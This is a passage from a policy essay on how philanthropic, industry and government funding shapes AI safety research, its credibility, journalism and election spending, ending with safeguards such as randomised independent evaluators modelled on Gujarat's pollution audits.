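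*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined a much larger sample, about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It used the papers' acknowledgements to identify company funding. The industry-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, because some authors don't acknowledge their funders.

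Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Companies may have made the research more influential, for instance by supplying computing power, or they may have funded researchers who were already well known. There is little sign that companies favoured particular broad subjects. Language papers made up about 28% of all papers at the ten conferences and 31% of the industry-funded ones, while computer vision made up about 27% of both. Companies could still have favoured certain questions within each subject, which this comparison would miss.

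*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) compares grants and papers within AI safety itself. It sets about $764 million of individual grants against counts of research papers by topic. In several cases the two moved separately:

- Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, grew from about 34 papers in 2020 to 657 in 2025. The dataset has only about $1 million of grants for it.
- Evaluations had no individually listed grants before 2024, although the group that became METR started in 2022. By mid-2026 the total was about $97 million, mostly from governments.
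- Training models on human preferences, which began partly as safety research, grew from 25 papers in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. It has no grants of its own in the dataset.

The dataset undercounts some of this money because it doesn't attribute general grants to particular topics and leaves out what AI companies spend on their own researchers. Anthropic's interpretability team alone probably costs far more than $1 million. Still, the figures suggest that a topic can grow quickly without donors if companies have their own reasons to pay for it.

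Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research about $25 million between 2021 and 2023. Redwood had a formal agenda for its work on AI control only by 2023, so the earliest grants can't have been a response to that agenda. Redwood's researchers seem to have developed it while they had funding, much as HHMI hopes its scientists will do.

The FTX Future Fund paid at least $18.7 million to AI safety in 2022 before it failed with the collapse of FTX. The number of AI safety papers still rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023. The loss hurt particular groups, but so much attention followed ChatGPT that the total is almost no help in judging what FTX's grantees would have done if the funding had continued.

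Counting papers also doesn't show how people come to agree on what matters. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied four activities that hold the field together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. A student might meet the field's ideas in a university group, take its career advice, and later apply for its grants. By then she agrees with the funder, so a study that began with her application would conclude that the funder had selected someone who already shared its views. But if the same funder had paid for the university group and the career advice, its money might have helped to form those views years earlier.

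### Two funders that changed direction

Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money now goes to AI. An analysis of the 89 organisations in its 2025 results put the share at about 86%, with biosecurity second at 7%. The AI share could be from 82% to 89%, depending on how one classifies groups that work on several subjects. The fund previously supported a wider mix, including more work on nuclear war and on preparing for disasters of any kind.

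Many of SFF's earlier grantees had themselves moved into AI in the previous year or two. They may have done so to get funding, or they may have watched AI improve and reached the same conclusion as SFF's evaluators. If disaster researchers who relied on other funders moved into AI just as often, SFF's money probably wasn't the main reason.

For reasons that had less to do with the quality of the research, Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced in June 2024 that it would leave a handful of areas and not enter new ones for the time being. The areas it left had accounted for less than 5% of its annual grants. Lightcone said it lost institutional support because of political and institutional constraints, though Moskovitz later helped to fund Lightcone Commons.

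A cut that is small for a funder can be very large for a research area. Suppose a foundation gives away $600 million a year, including $4 million of the $5 million that supports a small area. If the foundation stops funding that area, it cuts less than 1% of its giving, but the area loses 80% of its money. Researchers may have to find other work even if they still think the area is just as important. Groups in neighbouring areas may also become more cautious about what they propose. This influence would be hard to detect because the abandoned ideas never become applications.

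### The case for steering research

Funders can reply that changing which research gets done is their job. If a donor's grants didn't affect the choice of topics, they would mostly pay for work that would have happened anyway. Myers notes that scientists have incentives to be first and to gain prestige, so the topics they prefer may not be the ones that would help society most. Government funders such as the NIH also set aside money for neglected subjects.

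AI safety funders are open about wanting to change which research gets done. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) asked researchers to prepare for AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a deliberately narrow approach and says unaligned superintelligence is almost certain to cause an existential catastrophe. If that is right, spreading the money evenly across every kind of AI research would be a serious mistake.

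Some grantmakers also create the projects they fund, which *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* calls active grantmaking. They might write a plan for a new organisation and look for founders, or suggest that an existing grantee start a new line of work. This directly influences which research gets done, since the idea comes from the funder. It may also be necessary. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, said its staff had been surprised by how few excellent technical projects were ready for funding. He also blamed a shortage of grantmakers, so some good projects may have gone unnoticed.

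The case for steering is strongest when many funders with different views do it. If one of twenty equal funders misjudges the risks, the other nineteen can still support the work it neglects. Coefficient Giving supplies roughly half the money in AI safety, and several other grantmakers come from the same circles. A mistake about which risks matter could therefore affect most of the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites a similar concern from Ahmed and colleagues, who describe a close community that relies heavily on trust and reputation.

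Academic researchers might notice such a mistake, but many of them work outside this community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own institutions and so avoided academia's problems, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A donor could reduce the risk of missing a mistake by setting aside money for people who think the donor is wrong. Ordinary steering won't produce such grants, because the critics' proposals will look weak to anyone who shares the donor's assumptions.

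### Does the money draw attention away from present harms?

AI ethics researchers study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination. Some argue that wealthy donors have made speculative disasters seem more important than documented injuries. The evidence supports them on which work gets funded. The largest AI safety funders say they are mainly concerned with catastrophic risks, and they choose grantees accordingly. SFF has a track for people whom AI might leave behind, but that track's evaluators directed only 5% of the money in 2025 and 13% in 2026.

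It is less clear that research on present harms has lost money as a result. Moskovitz and Tuna's other large causes include global health, so money they didn't spend on AI safety might have gone to malaria nets rather than to studies of biased hiring software. Research on present harms also has other sources of support. Gnewuch and colleagues found that public bodies and nonprofits had funded about half of the AI papers in their sample, which covered all subjects.

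The competition for people and attention may matter more. A graduate student can write only one thesis, and a legislator may have time for only one AI bill. If AI safety groups can offer fellowships and jobs that AI ethics groups can't match, students who care about both may choose safety. Researchers could test this by comparing the careers of people who narrowly won such fellowships with those of people who narrowly missed them. Some work serves both fields, such as a test of whether a model deceives its users, which could help prevent fraud today and a loss of control later.

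### Does it favour work that AI companies welcome?

Other critics think the field's funding favours research that AI companies can accept, or even sell. They can point to training on human preferences, a technique that safety researchers helped to develop and that became a standard part of making commercial chatbots. It made the chatbots more useful and probably safer in some ways, but it also helped companies to sell them. Interpretability could become commercial too, now that investors value the interpretability company Goodfire at more than $1 billion.

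In 2026, a critic within effective altruism developed this concern into an argument about "Moloch", a term from an essay by the writer Scott Alexander for situations in which competition drives everyone towards a result nobody wanted. Effective altruism led many people to AI safety, and some of them became rich working at companies such as Anthropic. They now give to the groups that oversee those companies. Each donor may sincerely choose the best group he knows of, but donors who share an employer, friends and advisers will tend to choose similar groups. Groups that want to stop or sharply restrict Anthropic may then receive less, without anyone deciding to punish them.

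The critic concedes that this is closer to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its overseers, than to a competitive trap. Several things could also prevent it. Governments and older foundations, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, are paying for more AI safety work. Anthropic's employees disagree with each other, and grantmakers may have safeguards the critic doesn't know about. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. But its annual totals for Open Philanthropy, which add up to about $305 million, stop in 2024, and Coefficient gave $409 million in 2025 alone.

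The argument's main strength is that it makes predictions. If the critic is right, three things should happen within five years.

Anthropic shares could easily supply more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits. If other funders kept giving the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026, donors with Anthropic wealth would need to give about $1.2 billion a year to reach that share. That is less than 2% of what the company's staff pledges and matches were worth shortly after the listing. Reaching 40% would show that the field depends on this money, but not that the money had changed the research.

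**Groups that recommend binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the field.** The early evidence is mixed. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million, while grassroots campaigners still say they are badly underfunded. If Manifund's forecasts are right, the funding it lists will more than triple between 2025 and 2026, so even a campaign group that doubled its income would grow more slowly than the field. Donors might also give such a group less because they doubt its campaign will work.

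**METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.** This prediction is the hardest to interpret, because METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. If Anthropic's staff give billions, METR could fall behind because of its own rule, even if all those employees wanted to support it.

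The critic would accept being wrong if the field got more than half its money from outside the industry and its findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. That condition overlaps with the first prediction, since Anthropic shares could supply 45% of the money and non-industry sources the other 55%. The second prediction would be more informative if it compared evaluators of similar size that accept the same kinds of donations, to see whether those that published damaging findings about Anthropic received less from its shareholders over the next two years.

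## Does the source of the money change whether people believe the work?

When Millrace published its finding about its donor's company, a legislator's aide put the paper aside because of who had paid for it. Several experiments have tested how common this reaction is by showing people the same study with different funders named. These experiments used studies of drugs and food, so they can only suggest how readers might treat research on AI.

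### How doctors react to a drug company's name

*A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The trials varied in rigour, and the summaries listed the funder as a drug company, as NIH, or not at all. Doctors trusted the rigorous trials more, but at every level of rigour they trusted a trial less if a company had paid for it. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one.

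Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors marked down good and bad trials by similar amounts. This is hard to justify, because a large, well-designed trial leaves a sponsor less room to influence the result. The researchers thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funder, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012). *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a commentary in NEJM, sided with the doctors and noted that they had known the trials were invented and that the study was about funding.

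People who know that a study is about funding will pay attention to the funder, so two other experiments hid their purpose. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) used summaries of 75 real trials, and *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) used an invented antipsychotic drug.

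| Experiment | Participants | Effect of naming the company, compared with naming no funder |
|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 269 American doctors, who knew the purpose | Odds of being willing to prescribe about a third lower |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | 354 French general practitioners | Confidence 0.2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| Tijdink and colleagues | 395 Dutch psychiatrists | Credibility 0.12 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10 |

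The French and Dutch differences are small enough to be chance. Confidence fell by 0.4 points when the French summaries also listed the authors' own ties to the company, but that could be chance too. The French experiment was large enough to detect only a big effect, so it could have missed a moderate one. Some of the French doctors may also have assumed that a company had paid for the trial even when the summary didn't say so.

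On average, the Dutch psychiatrists gave 8 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence a study's results, but they didn't apply this belief to the summary they read. They did rate a positive result 0.8 points less credible than a negative one.

Doctors may therefore discount a study heavily when someone points out who funded it, but hardly at all when they notice the funder themselves. If readers of AI research react the same way, a funding disclosure at the end of a Millrace paper would do little harm to its credibility, but an opponent who kept repeating the donor's name could do a lot.

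### Whether other partners restore trust

An organisation that takes company money might hope to reassure people by adding a university or a government agency as a partner. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* tested this in two experiments, with 526 and 627 Americans recruited online. Each person read about a planned food study and rated how fairly the partners would run it, from 1 to 7. The 15 combinations of partners each included one or more of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government agency, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning nonprofit.

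Including Kellogg's lowered the fairness rating by 0.92 points for a study of trans fats and by 0.73 for a study of genetically modified grain. Including the Union of Concerned Scientists raised it by 0.41 for the trans fats study and 0.27 for the grain study. Including the university or the government agency made no clear difference.

| Partners | Fairness, trans fats | Fairness, modified grain |
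|---|---|---|
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's and the other three | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| The other three without Kellogg's | 5.29 | 5.03 |

Adding all three partners closed 56% of the gap in the first experiment and 79% in the second. These percentages are rough, because each average comes from only 26 to 44 people. In a third experiment, 222 people explained their views in writing. Of those who judged a partnership that included Kellogg's, 77% wrote something negative, compared with 28% of the others.

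The UK's Alignment Project combines government, company and charitable money in a similar way. If people judge AI research as they judged these food studies, the government's involvement might reassure them less than that of a group known for criticising AI companies. But the participants rated plans without seeing any results, and a finished paper gives readers more evidence to judge.

### How disclosure can make advice worse

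Disclosure can also change how the person giving advice behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar. Other students acted as advisers, who could examine the jar more closely and suggest a figure. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough to cancel out the extra exaggeration, so they did worse than guessers who hadn't been told.

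The advisers may have felt that listeners who had been warned were responsible for their own mistakes, or they may have exaggerated because they expected listeners to discount their advice. Millrace's director could do the same. Once she has printed the donor's name on the paper, she may worry less about having moved the finding to the fourth page. But she has more to lose than a student guessing about a jar, because other researchers may test the same model and publish a different answer.

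### Public attacks on AI safety funding

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Outside organisations had paid for science fellows in Congress for decades, and fellows take their instructions from the office they work in. But a legislator who accepts a free AI expert lets someone else choose the expert. Critics had reason to ask who was choosing, although knowing that wouldn't show whether a particular fellow gave bad advice.

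Groups accused of being part of a funded network have sometimes replied without addressing the accusation. When a Canadian news site published an article called "Doom Inc.", the Canadian safety group AIGS replied that 83% of Americans thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. This shows that the concern is widespread, but not that AIGS is free of its funders' influence.

In 2025 David Sacks gave the funding argument a slogan, the "Doomer Industrial Complex". That autumn, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal orders to hand over documents or testify) to several nonprofits that had criticised it. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its restructuring, and the nonprofit Encode had filed a brief supporting his case. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company found it suspicious that several organisations opposed the restructuring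 at the same time. Encode said it had no funding from Musk.

OpenAI suspected that its critics might share a funder because they shared a position. This is weak reasoning when people have other obvious reasons to hold that position, and many people without Musk's money objected to a charity giving up some of its control over a company. A court may need to know who is behind a legal brief, but answering a broad subpoena is expensive for a small nonprofit, so sending one can discourage criticism.

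The attacks increased sharply in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that was viewed 173 million times. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) wrote that allies of the company backed organisations that warn about AI. Bass made a similar charge in a thread, and claimed that the same donors paid for frightening news articles and for the evaluators who would deal with the danger those articles described. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared safety evaluators with the experts who had advised social media companies on disinformation.

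*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a memo circulating in the White House said effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and placed Dario Amodei among the movement's founders. A political adviser to President Trump who doesn't work for the White House wrote the memo. Amodei says he is not an effective altruist, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said she doesn't identify with the term. These denials respond to the claim about membership, but they don't change the family and financial ties between Anthropic and the movement's funders.

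Some of the accused groups have criticised Anthropic in public. On 18 November, shortly before the company listed its shares, the Center for AI Safety signed a statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the technology it warns about. The centre headlined its announcement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). A front group for Anthropic would be very unlikely to attack it so close to the listing. A determined critic could also find a financial motive for the centre's criticism, because its co-founder Dan Hendrycks has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

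### Who pays for the attacks

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a cult or criticising METR. All nine became more common immediately after Coxon resigned. The accounts that spread them most included the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation and gets much of its money from that firm's founders. Innovation Council Action, another political group, was also active. It has David Sacks's approval and planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the 2026 elections, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*.

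So people with a large financial interest in AI fund part of this campaign, but the evidence doesn't show that they fund most of it. Johnston searched for particular keywords, so his results can't show what share of all criticism comes from the industry, and he tracked who posted but not who was paid. He also found many posts by people with no known ties to AI companies, including a few on the left who think warnings about AI are industry hype.

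Johnston has an interest of his own, because he runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies and received one of OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025. He acknowledges that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too. His main point is that people who tell the public to look at who funds others should expect scrutiny of their own funding.

### Paying for journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for fellows who report on AI in established newsrooms. In October 2026 it announced a fund for newsrooms and reporting projects, worth $10 million by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). That would pay for more than 80 reporters for a year if each cost $120,000. Tani describes the centre as close to the AI safety movement, and Coefficient Giving is among its past funders.

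Trust matters especially in journalism because readers can't check much of what they read. They rarely see a reporter's notes, don't know the names of confidential sources, and never learn which stories the editor turned down. Many also won't know that somebody outside the newspaper pays the reporter.

Suppose a newspaper has two technology reporters, who write mainly about gadgets and company profits, and a grant pays for a third to cover AI accidents. Even if all her stories are accurate and her editor treats her like everyone else, readers will see more about AI accidents than before, because a funder paid for that subject and nobody paid for a reporter on, say, the benefits of AI in hospitals. The editor will also have a reason to keep the funder happy when the grant comes up for renewal.

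Newsrooms have good reasons to accept outside money for AI coverage. AI is technical, many newspapers have cut staff, and AI companies employ large publicity departments. Without the money, a newspaper might print the companies' announcements with little scrutiny. Readers would be better off with a funded reporter than with none, as long as the newspaper discloses the funding and its editor can turn down the funder's ideas.

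The centre also publishes Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, whose coverage gives some evidence of how independent such journalism can be. Transformer has investigated OpenAI's political activity, as a critic would expect, but it has also accused a leading safety campaign, which is on its own side, of hiding its donors. One article isn't conclusive. A better test would compare stories by Tarbell fellows with their colleagues' stories about the same events, and check whether the fellows chose different experts or made more mistakes that favoured one side.

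### Election money from both sides

The campaign that Transformer criticised was Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors. It passes money to three super PACs, including one for Democrats and one for Republicans. Super PACs have to name their donors, but when the money comes from a nonprofit, the public record shows only the nonprofit's name.

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to super PACs. Its only publicly known donor, Anthropic, had given $20 million on the condition that none of it went to influencing federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, whom Public First Action declined to name.

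Anthropic's condition has a limited effect, because one donor's money can free up another's. Suppose Public First Action wanted to spend $20 million on research and public education and $5.5 million on elections, and its anonymous donors gave $5.5 million. Without Anthropic, it would have had to choose between the two. With Anthropic paying for the research and education, it could spend the full $5.5 million on elections. Anthropic has since raised its total contribution to $40 million.

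Leading the Future, the main opponent, names all its direct donors, but it also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

| | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Anthropic, $40m to the nonprofit | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25m each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25m |
| Donors to the super PACs | Named, except for at least $5.5m | All named |
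| Main aim | Stronger safeguards | Light regulation, with one national law overriding state laws |
| Spending on Alex Bores | About $15m for him | More than $8.1m against him |

The figures for Bores, who helped write New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress, come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). He lost his primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists the donors.

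Hiding its donors is awkward for a group that puts "Accountability and Transparency" at the top of its AI policy agenda. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 directly to the super PAC under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Many American groups do use it, but voters still cannot tell whether, for instance, the anonymous donors own shares in AI companies. Some donors may fear harassment, especially after the attacks in September, but people on the other side who gave openly may fear it too.

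Leading the Future's openness has limits too. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gives in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the elections. Hashim and Irwin reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that he withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. Later election records still credited the Brockmans with $25 million, so the withdrawn donation was probably in addition to that sum.

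OpenAI's staff also show why it is risky to guess people's views from their employer. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that the employees who gave most to political causes donated hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him, while OpenAI's president was funding the campaign against him.

The November election results don't clearly show whether voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats overall, so a candidate's party predicted the result better than the source of the AI money did.

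The super PACs became more cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. The groups may also have wanted to befriend likely winners, a common reason to spend on safe seats.

Both sides are well funded. Gage counts $44.4 million in spending by groups that want stronger rules, including some that focus on jobs and corporate power, and $27.9 million by groups close to the industry.

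### When a funding source is evidence

It is a fallacy to conclude that a claim is wrong solely because of who funded it, but funding can still be evidence. A Cochrane review found that company-sponsored drug studies reach favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as others. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide for people planning trials, gives the margin of uncertainty as 1.19 to 1.51.

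An invented example shows how much a study's funding should affect a reader's confidence in its result. Suppose half of all new drugs work. Independent studies report favourable results for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't, or 50% overall. Company studies report favourable results for 90% and 44%, or 67% overall, which is 1.34 times the independent rate.

| Chance that the drug works | Independent study | Company study |
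|---|---|---|
| Before any study | 50% | 50% |
| After a favourable conclusion | 80% | 67% |
| After an unfavourable conclusion | 20% | 15% |

A drug company's favourable study of its own drug is weaker evidence than a favourable independent study, but it should still make the reader more confident that the drug works. If the company reports an unfavourable result, that is stronger evidence than the same result from an independent study, because the company had a reason to avoid that conclusion.

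The funder also matters much less once someone checks the work. If an independent team repeats the favourable company study and gets the same answer, the chance that the drug works rises from 67% to 89%. If both studies had been independent, it would be 94%, so distrust of the sponsor now makes a difference of five percentage points.

These numbers may exaggerate the discount that company studies deserve, because companies may pay mainly for trials they expect to succeed.

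Readers of a drug company's research know which way it is likely to be biased, but readers of AI safety research often don't. If METR says that an Anthropic model is fairly safe, a reader might suspect it of protecting some of its donors' Anthropic shares. But other donors give because they fear AI, and they would not welcome that conclusion. A reader who can't tell which interest is stronger should be less certain of METR's conclusion, but has no good reason to assume that the model is more dangerous than METR says, or less.

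How much readers discount a piece of work because of its funding should depend on how much they have to take on trust. The donor's name adds very little reason for doubt when a critic can rerun Millrace's experiment, and much more when the model is unreleased and the company has removed half of the evidence from the report. A campaign advertisement deserves even more suspicion, because its makers are trying to win and can leave out whatever doesn't help.

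Readers can also use funding information to decide what to check. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, recommends that authors describe exactly what the funder did in the design, analysis and writing. Readers can then look for the likely problems, such as a comparison treatment that is easy to beat or a missing result. Readers of an AI evaluation might ask who chose the tests, whether the company saw a draft, and whether the evaluator left any tests out of its report.

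The argument about Coxon shows how funding can become a distraction. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) cited a report that Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme funded by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel, who leads his own AI projects, admitted that he couldn't confirm the figure. Coxon then worked at OpenAI for about three years, moved to Anthropic, and reportedly left two months before he would have received his shares. The AI companies could offer him much more money than the scholarship did, so if money had decided his opinions, they would probably have had more influence on him.

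Goertzel also made a better argument, which doesn't depend on the scholarship. He said that Coxon had been worried about AI before he joined the companies. If so, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence that he saw something alarming inside them, because he might have left anyway. His warning could still be true, but readers should judge it mainly by his reasons, as they would a warning from someone who had never worked there.

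The Foundation for Freedom Online's case against METR is weaker still. The foundation says that METR works with the research organisation RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the US government, and that METR's chief executive has supported open borders. Neither point gives METR a reason to misjudge an AI model or identifies an error in its work. METR's free tokens from AI companies and its staff's friendships with those companies' employees are much more relevant.

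Critics who cite funding should say what evidence would change their minds. If they treat a group's praise of Anthropic as loyalty and its criticism as a disguise, nothing the group publishes could count in its favour, and they have stopped using funding as evidence. They should also apply the same test to people they agree with. Someone who dismisses METR because of its donors' shares, but accepts Leading the Future's claims about the cost of regulation, is using donors as an excuse to ignore an opponent. Safety groups make the same mistake if they dismiss an objection because Andreessen Horowitz helped to spread it. Bak-Coleman's complaint that AEF-1 doesn't cover recent jobs is correct no matter who repeats it, and anyone can confirm it by reading the standard.

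## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Funding affects which AI safety groups exist, what they do, and whether people believe them. Most safeguards reduce a funder's influence over groups that already exist, but do much less for people whose proposals nobody funds.

| Safeguard | What it mainly reduces | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register of funding | Suspicion of hidden donors | Selection and influence | Donors who want privacy may not give |
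| Recusal | Favours to friends and employers | Views that everyone in the room shares | Lost expertise |
| Ban on editorial control | Direct interference with findings | Fear of losing the next grant | Very little |
| Refusing certain money | Influence and suspicion from those sources | Dependence on the remaining donors | Lost income |
| Cap on one donor's share | Influence of the largest donor | Selection, if the donors think alike | A smaller budget or more fundraising |
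| Several funders | Influence of each funder | Interests the funders share | More applications and reports |
| Multi-year unrestricted gift | Pressure before a renewal | Selection and suspicion | The funder can't easily correct a mistake |
| Endowment | Pressure from all later funders | The founding donor's choice of group | About 25 years' budget in advance |
| Selling shares | The donor's interest in a company | The donor's opinions | Any later rise in the share price |
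| Pool that hides who paid for what | The wish to please one donor | Interests the donors share | Less public information |

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Researchers have tested few of these safeguards properly. In the best test, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat got their work and their pay (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

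Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules already included safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Even so, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, and some auditors apparently never took the measurements.

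The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements.
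4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their measurements matched the colleges'.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of measurements as within the legal limit. For particles from boilers, they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of measurements. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

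The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those slightly above it had little reason to clean up even when auditors told the truth. A few very high readings in the comparison group also made the fall look larger, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers limited the effect of the most extreme 1%.

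Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the system cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits. They followed it for only two years, and warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### What an AI evaluation system could copy

AI companies can usually choose who tests their unreleased models. An independent body could instead keep a list of qualified evaluators, pick one at random for each new model, and pay a fixed fee. If it arranged 20 evaluations a year at $300,000 each and had other evaluators repeat four of them, the fees would total $7.2 million, about 0.4% of what Manifund expects the funders on its list to give in 2026.

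Repeating a test should be easier in one way than it was in Gujarat, because a company can keep an exact copy of a model, while a factory's emissions can change in the days between two visits. The body would still have to make sure that both evaluators got the same copy and the same access.

Pay for accuracy would be harder to copy, because researchers don't agree on how to measure a model's tendency to deceive, as chemists do on how to measure sulphur dioxide in a chimney. If evaluators earned more for matching each other, they might all adopt the same methods and miss the same problems. Duflo and colleagues mention an idea from economic theory that might work better, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. The body could give evaluators a model with a deliberately hidden fault and pay more to those who found it.

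AI also has fewer evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, and not all of them could test every kind of risk. An evaluator may need months to learn how a company works, so random assignments would probably have to last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields such as financial auditing for the same reason.

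Copying only part of the system might achieve little. The sample was too small to test the four parts separately, although reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. The researchers think that a central pool without random assignment would have let factories shop for a lenient auditor. Gujarat could also close a factory that failed to submit an audit, whereas an AI company can turn an evaluator away unless a law or contract stops it.

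### Which money organisations refuse

Rules on whose money to accept vary a lot, and the table compares four of them. Encode, which campaigns on AI policy, states its rules in *Donate*, and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, states its rules in *Our funding*.

| Organisation | What it refuses | What it can still accept |
|---|---|---|
| Astralis Foundation | Money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, and political parties active in AI policy | Gifts from outside shareholders |
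| METR | Money from AI companies, and donations that frontier AI staff make or direct | SFF grants, free tokens and government contracts |
| Encode | Money from corporations, foreign governments and frontier AI executives | Gifts from other AI company staff |
| CFG | Money from political parties; governments or corporations as primary funders | Smaller government or corporate grants |

Astralis has the broadest rule on which funding to refuse. According to Manifund, no single donor dominates its pool. It had raised more than $60 million in 2026 by August, so a fund can refuse all the sources this rule covers and still grow. But Astralis makes grants to other groups, so it can give less in a bad year without dismissing researchers. Transluce would have lost 38% of its 2025 revenue if it had refused gifts from AI company staff.

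Encode accepts donations from rank-and-file employees because it says they "strongly wish to see their own industry regulated". An engineer has less say over a company's policy than an executive does, and may take a risk by supporting its critics. But an engineer may own more shares than an executive who joined last year, so a limit based on the value of a donor's shares would address the financial interest more directly. CFG's rule depends on what "primary" means. A company that supplied 20% of the budget might not count as a primary funder, but its withdrawal would still leave a large gap in CFG's budget.

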